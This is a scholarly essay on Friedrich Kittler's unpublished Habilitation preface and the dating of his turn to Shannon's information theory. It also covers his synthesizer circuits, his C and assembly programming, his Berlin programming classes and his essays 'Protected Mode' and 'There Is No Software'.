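Kittler learned of the committee's request shortly before Christmas 1982, when the dean, Volker Schupp, wrote to ask him for "an addition, perhaps an introduction", of 10 to 20 pages. Kittler wrote back in January to ask when the preface was due. Schupp answered that there was no deadline. He had suggested an introduction with the book's future readers in mind, but a conclusion or a separate treatise would do just as well. Kittler wrote a 25-page preface.

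Kittler started it at Stanford on a machine he called a typewriter monster, and five pages of that draft survive in Marbach. In Freiburg he wrote a new version on the IBM golf-ball typewriter he had used for the thesis, and sent it to Schupp on 19 July 1983.

The book came out in 1985 without the preface, and nobody has yet established why. The simplest guess is that Kittler no longer needed the preface once it had satisfied the committee, but that cannot be the full explanation, because he returned to it in 1987, when the publisher was preparing a second edition. Hiller found a publication list on which Kittler dated the preface October 1987, the month that edition appeared. A footnote in the revised typescript still refers to page numbers in the thesis, another sign that he meant to print the two together. But the second edition contained only a short afterword, and Hiller leaves open what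 became of the plan. Sprenger considers the afterword more or less a condensed preface, while Hiller traces it to an essay Kittler wrote in July 1986. Either way, the afterword contained the main points, so there was less reason to print all 25 pages of the preface.

The preface was still unpublished when Kittler died. Holl and Pias printed the 1983 version along with the evaluations. Winthrop-Young's English translation follows the 1987 version.

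The two differ most at the beginning and the end. In 1987 Kittler pasted a strip of paper about four centimetres high over his name and the title of the book. On it he had typed two sentences from a textbook on semiconductor circuits, according to which a device cannot distinguish a pseudo-random sequence from a truly random one if the sequence takes longer to repeat than the device can remember. In copying them he typed one "un-" too many, so his device cannot "un-distinguish" the two. Hiller attaches much importance to this slip, which may just be a typing error, and to the appearance of a "device" where the author's name had been.

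At the end Kittler added a page and a half, beginning with a quotation from Bertolt Brecht about love. In it he connected information theory with the body and the senses, and said more about the part gender plays in the book. He also made a small pencil correction to a sentence about Claude Shannon, and this correction is important for dating his ideas.

### When Kittler read Shannon

Shannon's information theory includes a diagram of five connected parts. A source selects a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, a channel carries the signal and exposes it to noise, a receiver turns it back into a message, and the message arrives at a destination, or sink. Linguists and psychologists often reduce this to sender, channel and receiver, because a person who speaks is both the source and the transmitter. Shannon needed to distinguish the source from the transmitter because they are separate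 in a telephone system.

*Discourse Networks* appears to follow the diagram, with mothers as the source, poetry as the channel and philosophy as the sink in its first half. Kittler himself recommended this reading. Other scholars based a history of their field on it. According to that history, German media studies began around 1980, when Kittler put literary studies on a mathematical footing. Holl and Pias repeated a version of this history when they introduced the evaluations in 2012.

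Hiller checked the story against the papers in Marbach and found that the sequence was wrong. Kittler did not name Shannon in the thesis he submitted. He mentioned "information theories" without naming anyone and never used the term "sink". In the Stanford draft of the preface, from early 1983, he wrote of senders, receivers and administrators of literary texts and said he was following media studies and pragmalinguistics, the study of how people use language in context. Shannon first appears in the version of July 1983. Hiller therefore concludes that Kittler took up Shannon's theory between February and July of that year.

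Kittler seems to have still been learning Shannon's theory at this point. In the preface he criticized other literary scholars for cutting the source out of Shannon's diagram, but he left out the sink himself. In an English essay of April 1984 he was still writing of "Shannon's four functions". The printed text of a lecture he gave in Passau that October includes all five and cites the German edition of Shannon, but the typescript is missing, so he may have added the fifth before the lecture went to press. The pencil correction in the margin of the revised preface adds the missing word, *Senke* ("sink").

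A letter of 10 July 1983 points to the same months. In it, Kittler told Günter Bose and Erich Brinkmann, who were then going to publish the book, that in a "heroic" mood he had replaced the "sentimental" mottoes of its two halves with equations from Euler and Bolzano. The thesis had by then been with the reviewers for about a year, so the equations, the book's most visibly mathematical feature, were a late addition.

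Kittler's own memory supports part of this. In a 2007 interview he said that he had come to Shannon "rather late", during his first stay in Santa Barbara in 1985 or 1986. He had left his soldering equipment at home, he said, and in the American library he found Goethe more or less next to Shannon on the shelves. The date must be wrong, because he had already named Shannon in 1983. He is much more likely to have come to Shannon at Stanford, though he was certainly right that it was late.

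Kittler may still have heard of Shannon before 1983. Sprenger writes that he was unaware of Shannon's work while writing the thesis, which goes a little too far. In early 1976 Kittler read a book by the sociologist Rolf Ziegler that included the five-part diagram. But Ziegler explained it as a three-stage model and warned against applying it carelessly to human communication. Hiller more cautiously says that Kittler wrote the thesis without explicit knowledge of the mathematical theory. The evaluations are consistent with this, since the reviewers hardly mentioned information theory, although they attacked nearly everything else.

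The thesis is therefore poor evidence that German media studies came out of mathematics. Kittler wrote it with Foucault's discourse analysis, a simple model of communication familiar from linguistics and psychology, and a vocabulary he picked up from building electronic circuits. Neumann still called it a contribution to Medienwissenschaft, though hardly anyone in Germany then used that word for work on anything but film, radio and television. Kittler added information theory later, first in a text his examiners had asked him to write.

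For the third edition of *Discourse Networks*, in 1995, Kittler added a sentence about Shannon to a passage on psychoanalysis that otherwise goes back to the 1982 typescript. Anyone who reads only that edition or the fourth finds Shannon's name in the main text and can easily assume it was there when the committee read it. Shannon's diagram may still be a good way to read the book, but these later editions make it look like the book's starting point.

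## The synthesizer, the computer and the programming classes

Kittler was building electronic circuits long before he bought his first PC in 1989. His estate in Marbach contains orders for components from as early as 1972, when he was still writing his dissertation. Scholars have used both the synthesizer and the computer to explain *Discourse Networks*, but Kittler had only the synthesizer at home when he wrote it.

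### The synthesizer

An analogue synthesizer makes sound from changing voltages. The player connects its modules with cables, and each module has its own job, such as generating or filtering a tone. Kittler's was an extended version of the Formant, a do-it-yourself design that the electronics publisher Elektor brought out from 1977. *U-A-I-SCHHHHH* (Döring and Sonntag 2018) describes what remains of it. Five metal cubes, each with three to five circuit boards, are in Marbach. Döring and Sonntag, who are editing the circuits for the collected writings, keep the parts of a sixth in Berlin. They suspect it is a device that was meant for a 1993 exhibition in Zurich but turned out to be broken. The project's papers, mostly circuit notes and orders for parts, come to just over a thousand sheets.

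The oscillator module generates the tone. In a common design, current flows into a capacitor until the voltage reaches a set level, then the circuit empties the capacitor and starts again. This happens hundreds of times a second, and a loudspeaker turns the repeated rise and fall in voltage into a note. A higher voltage from the keyboard fills the capacitor faster, which raises the pitch.

In March 2012 Sonntag and a team of engineers and media scholars opened the synthesizer at Humboldt University, in a staging modelled on Rembrandt's painting of an anatomy lesson. *Austreibung des Eigennamens aus dem Nachlass "Kittler"* (2019), a paper from the university, reports that the oscillator circuit was almost identical to the Formant's. The wiring was more individual and left no room for repairs, so anyone who wanted to correct a mistake would have had to undo the soldered joints. The engineer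 Henry Westphal took this as a sign that Kittler had understood the circuit thoroughly, although an impatient amateur might also have wired it this way.

One of the five modules is probably the "Harmonizer", which changes the pitch of a voice without changing its speed. It converts the sound into numbers, stores them briefly and reads them out at a different rate. The converter chip is dated October 1983, so Kittler must have finished this module more than a year after he submitted his thesis. He also left sheets of machine instructions in octal numbers. They were probably meant for the module's processor, which would mean he was programming before he had a PC.

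Kittler does not seem to have composed any music on the synthesizer. In a 2000 interview, he said he chose music electronics because nobody could build a computer screen at home, but he could connect a circuit to his stereo. He said he followed designs from magazines at first and was making his own by the end.

Döring and Sonntag want the archive to move the cubes from the object store to the manuscripts. They argue that the circuits are as much a part of Kittler's writings as the typescripts. They have been rebuilding some of the circuits to understand them, which is slow because manufacturers no longer make certain parts. They bought two complete Formants and now own six originals of one scarce transistor component. A fire had destroyed part of Kittler's technical library, so they also bought whole years of old electronics magazines to reconstruct it.

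### Circuits and the argument of Discourse Networks

The editors aim to show that Kittler's theory and his circuits developed together. Their clearest example is a passage in *Discourse Networks* about the love between a mother and her son. They found that Kittler had paraphrased the definition of an oscillator from a standard circuit textbook by Ulrich Tietze and Christoph Schenk, without a footnote. He was building his own oscillator module at about the same time. Textbooks usually explain an oscillator as an amplifier that feeds part of its output back into its input, so it keeps going without an outside signal. This idea probably appealed to Kittler because he was writing about a love that sustains itself.

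The paraphrase is good evidence of where Kittler found his wording, but much weaker evidence of where he found his argument. His handout for the Freiburg colloquium of 1976 already had the book's basic structure, without any electronics. He had been ordering components for four years by then, and his private notes borrowed electronic terms, so circuits may have helped him think of that structure, though nobody has shown that he needed them.

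Kittler later claimed more in an interview published in 1996, which Niebisch quotes in *Close Writing*. He said he had drawn mothers, poetry and philosophy for himself like a circuit and had conceived the book as a machine from the start. In the same answer he called poetry a channel and philosophy a storage medium. This sounds like the information theory he took up only after submitting the thesis, so what he learned later probably influenced how he remembered the book.

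Other parallels between Kittler's circuits and his theory are less convincing. Kittler drew circuits on the backs of typescript pages from *Discourse Networks*, which shows that he did both kinds of work at the same desk. Döring also points to a converter in the sequencer module that keeps digitizing the incoming signal even when the circuit doesn't use the result. According to the data sheets, builders should pause it. Döring reads the constantly running converter as expressing in hardware the idea that noise, which Kittler identified with Lacan's real, cannot be stopped. That may be right, but leaving a chip running is also simpler than building the circuit to pause it. Döring grants that the circuits and the theory influenced each other, and that in some cases it makes no sense to ask which came first.

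### The first PC

In a 2015 article, Claus Pias, who had helped to publish the Habilitation evaluations, instead tied Kittler's theory to the personal computer and the hacker culture of the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that Kittler had played around with a PC like countless teenagers, but had found a theory of media built into it. Pias described *Discourse Networks* as "a hacking of Literary Studies".

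Holl (2017) called this tempting but "utterly wrong" in *Friedrich Kittler's Digital Legacy*, a study in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*. Susanne Holl was Kittler's partner, who met him during his Bochum years and inherited his copyright. (Ute Holl, who published the evaluations with Pias, is someone else.) Susanne Holl is close to her subject, but her case rests mainly on dated files, which other researchers can check once the archive gives them access.

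Kittler left more than 1.5 million files on his computers and disks. To search them, Holl used the Indexer, a program developed for the estate that lists files by date, name and content. It found no files by Kittler from 1980 to 1988, but 774 files of all kinds from 1989, many of them his. She matched 83 text files to six of his essays. These findings fit the typed papers in Marbach, which suggest that he gave up the typewriter for a word processor in the summer of 1989.

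The most useful file is a log in which Kittler recorded his troubles with the machine. He created it on 11 May 1989 under the name "Kritik", but the earliest date in it is March 1989, so he may have had the computer for a couple of months before he began keeping notes. One entry records a "fatal error" at ten in the evening on 11 August 1989. He renamed the file "maschine" in 1991, when he replaced his first PC, an Intel 386, with a 486. He continued the log under various names and last saved it on 18 August 2011, two months before he died.

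Holl admits that the Indexer had not yet taken in a considerable number of floppy disks. Their lists of contents show no file by Kittler from before 1989, but she does not regard that as sufficient proof. One of the disks holds a set of programming libraries dated February 1989. A modification date also records only the last time someone saved a file, so anything Kittler wrote in 1987 and changed in 1990 would appear under 1990. Even so, the typed papers make an earlier PC unlikely, and Kittler himself recalled in 2008 that his students in Bochum, where he began teaching in 1987, had "forced" a 386 on him.

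Even a PC bought in 1987 would be too late to support Pias's claim that Kittler's experience of the computer shaped his theory, because a list among Kittler's papers dates the completion of *Discourse Networks* to December 1981. Holl suggests that the theory instead shaped his experience of the computer, but she considers this only half true because of all the soldering he had done in between. Pias's comparison with hacking might still hold in a looser sense. If hacking means taking equipment apart and using it for something its makers did not intend, Kittler was doing that with a soldering iron while he wrote the book.

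### What Kittler programmed

The program that failed on that August evening was called TRIGMARK.C, short for "Trigramm Markov". It belonged to a family of text generators that Kittler wrote in the programming language C, using a method named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. The program reads a text and counts which letter, syllable or word follows which. It then writes a new text by choosing each next item at random, weighted by those counts.

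The German word ANANAS, "pineapple", shows how this works with letters. N follows two of its three As and S follows the third, so after an A the program picks N with probability 2/3 and S with probability 1/3. After an N it always picks A. Starting from A, it writes AS with probability 1/3, ANAS with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and ANANAS with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. It can also produce words longer than the original.

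A trigram program works with groups of three, choosing each item based on the previous two. In ANANAS, the pair NA is followed once by N and once by S, so the two are equally likely to come next. The more preceding items the program uses, the more its output resembles the source. Kittler was interested in these chains because Shannon had used them in his information theory to imitate English. The disk with the 1989 versions is defective, so Holl had to infer what they did from their names, but later versions survive.

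Krajewski, in the journal issue that Fliethmann introduced, recalls that Kittler's students fed the generator the whole of Heidegger's *Being and Time*, Kafka's *The Trial* and Goethe's *Wilhelm Meister*. He writes that the results came rather close to Heidegger but did not sound much like Kafka or Goethe.

Another group of programs drew Julia and Mandelbrot sets, the fractal pictures that were fashionable around 1990. Both sets come from one rule, which is to square a number z, add a constant c, and repeat with the result. Starting from zero with c = 1, the values run 0, 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing. With c = −1, they alternate between 0 and −1. The Mandelbrot set contains every c, including complex numbers, for which the values stay within limits. For a Julia set, c is fixed and the starting number varies. Gaston Julia studied such functions around the end of the First World War, when nobody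 could carry out enough repetitions to see the pictures. Kittler's programs appear in only a few places in his books, including *Aphrodite*, where he later printed code for drawing a fern.

Kittler often combined two languages to program mathematical functions. His program EULER.C, written in C, only reads the number of repetitions from the user and displays the result. A separate file does the calculation in assembly language, in which each command corresponds to a processor instruction. A version from 1998 needs 56 lines for a formula that mathematicians write in one. Kittler thought this method produced faster and more elegant code than a compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions. He also liked to run such a program one step at a time and watch the numbers change. Holl concludes that the real purpose of Kittler's programming was to explore mathematics, and that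 he chose the parts of mathematics that belonged to the history of computing.

His longest project was in computer graphics, where he worked on ray tracing and radiosity. A ray-tracing program follows the paths of light beams as they bounce off or pass through objects, and renders mirrors and glass well. A radiosity program divides the surfaces of a scene into small patches and calculates how much diffuse light each patch passes to the others, which produces soft shadows. Kittler's radiosity program has more than 4,200 lines and, as Niebisch points out, hardly any comments. He spent a sabbatical in the summer of 1998 improving it, sometimes going 48 hours without sleep, and sent the result to the two computer scientists whose algorithms he had started from. Krajewski remembers his disappointment when no reply came, though an excited one arrived about ten years later.

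Paul Feigelfeld, who used to look after Kittler's computers, regards *Optical Media* as a product of this work. The dates fit, but most of the lectures deal with older media, so the program can account for only part of them.

In her study, Holl dates Kittler's programming to July 1989 at the latest, because the disk that held TRIGMARK.C lists C programs from that month. This corrects her earlier statement to a colleague that he did not start programming until the 1990s.

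### The classes

Kittler believed that people in the humanities were illiterate in computing and that a university should correct this. His 1992 colloquium in Bochum was for advanced students and continued for a second semester. In Berlin he spent two of his eight weekly teaching hours on computing. A graphics programming course in the summer of 1994 began as a crash course in C and basic computer design, and later classes moved on to assembly language. In the mid-1990s the class tried to get a Silicon Graphics workstation running, which some of the students managed but Kittler did not.

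The group usually had three to five members and met on Thursday evenings in Kittler's office. According to Krajewski, so many students came to the first session each semester that some had to sit on the floor. Kittler then told them that they had to be able to operate a C compiler from the command line with all its options. He wrote one such command on the board, and about a third of the audience left. He spent the rest of the session philosophizing about the options, whose manual ran to 258 pages, and recommended a single textbook. Only the usual five came the following week.

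Kittler wanted programming to become as basic a skill as reading and writing, but he taught it as if the students already knew how. The classes had no fixed syllabus, and members brought whatever they were working on, which suited people with their own projects. Peter Berz wrote programs that found their way through mazes, Philipp von Hilgers used Markov chains for a "mind reading machine" inspired by Shannon, and Krajewski built a digital card index that he went on to develop for years. An attempt to make a computer recognize different kinds of handwriting failed. Holl adds that there were seldom any women in the group.

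Kittler's manual for the class opens with a "confession". In it, he excludes users of Atari and Macintosh computers and warns that obsolete problems take up too much room. He wrote that the part on the operating system DOS should shrink and the part on Unix should grow, citing the verse in which John the Baptist says that he must decrease and Christ must increase. Niebisch reads the manual as partly autobiographical, which helps explain why beginners would have struggled with it.

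### "Protected Mode" and "There Is No Software"

Kittler's two best-known essays on computers date from 1991 and 1992, just after the first years of the log. Holl calls Kittler's files from this time a "source code" for the essays. This claim is more convincing than most of the parallels between the synthesizer and *Discourse Networks*, because the notes and the essays are about the same machine.

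"Protected Mode" is about a feature of the 386. In the older "real mode", any program could use all the processor's instructions and reach any part of the available memory. In protected mode, the chip reserves some instructions and areas of memory for the operating system. Kittler saw this as a political arrangement built into the chip, in which manufacturers decided what users could do with their own computers and called the result user-friendliness or data protection. As he put it, industry had thereby condemned human beings to remain human. He also mocked trade magazines that warned readers they would go mad if they programmed in machine language.

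Kittler had a point about control, but protected mode also stops a faulty program from overwriting another program's memory or crashing the whole system. Linux, the free version of Unix that he adopted and praised, relies on protected mode for this purpose. Linux was attractive to someone with his concerns because anyone could read and change its code, which protected mode does not prevent.

"There Is No Software" goes further, arguing that software does not exist as a thing in its own right because no program can do anything without electrical charges in silicon. Kittler cited Germany's Federal Court of Justice in support of the point about electrical charges. A word processor relies on an operating system, which relies on more basic routines, and so on down to the processor, where there are only differences in voltage. Kittler argued that these layers hide the machine from its users, and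 he compared them to the one-way functions of cryptography, which are easy to calculate in one direction and very hard to reverse. He added that Alan Turing's imaginary computer had unlimited paper and time, whereas every real machine is limited by its hardware.

Kittler wrote software for more than twenty years while denying that there was any, which Holl calls a paradox. It is not quite a contradiction, because he denied only that programs exist independently of hardware, and he liked assembly language because it kept him close to the processor. But his own files are evidence against that claim. EULER.C survives in versions from September 1990 to July 2011, a period in which he replaced his computers several times and moved from DOS to Linux. What stayed the same while the hardware changed is normally called software. The assembly part of the program fits his thesis better, since he had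 to replace it when he changed operating systems.

His remedy has also become less practical. Holl points out that more layers separate programmers from the processor than in 1992, and that chips now carry out ray tracing and radiosity themselves. Programmers who followed Kittler in working at the level of the processor would gain control of one machine but could no longer move their work to another.

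Berry (2026) raises a different problem in *Vector Theory*. Kittler assumed that beneath all the layers was something discrete that a person could in principle read and trace through the logic gates. Berry argues that in today's AI systems the hidden layer is the structure of numerical weights, which is not symbolic in that sense. The weights are still stored in memory as ones and zeroes, so Kittler's claim about voltages holds for them too. But someone could follow every instruction the processor carries out and still not know why the system gave a particular answer, and the kind of literacy Kittler taught on Thursday evenings would not be enough to explain it.
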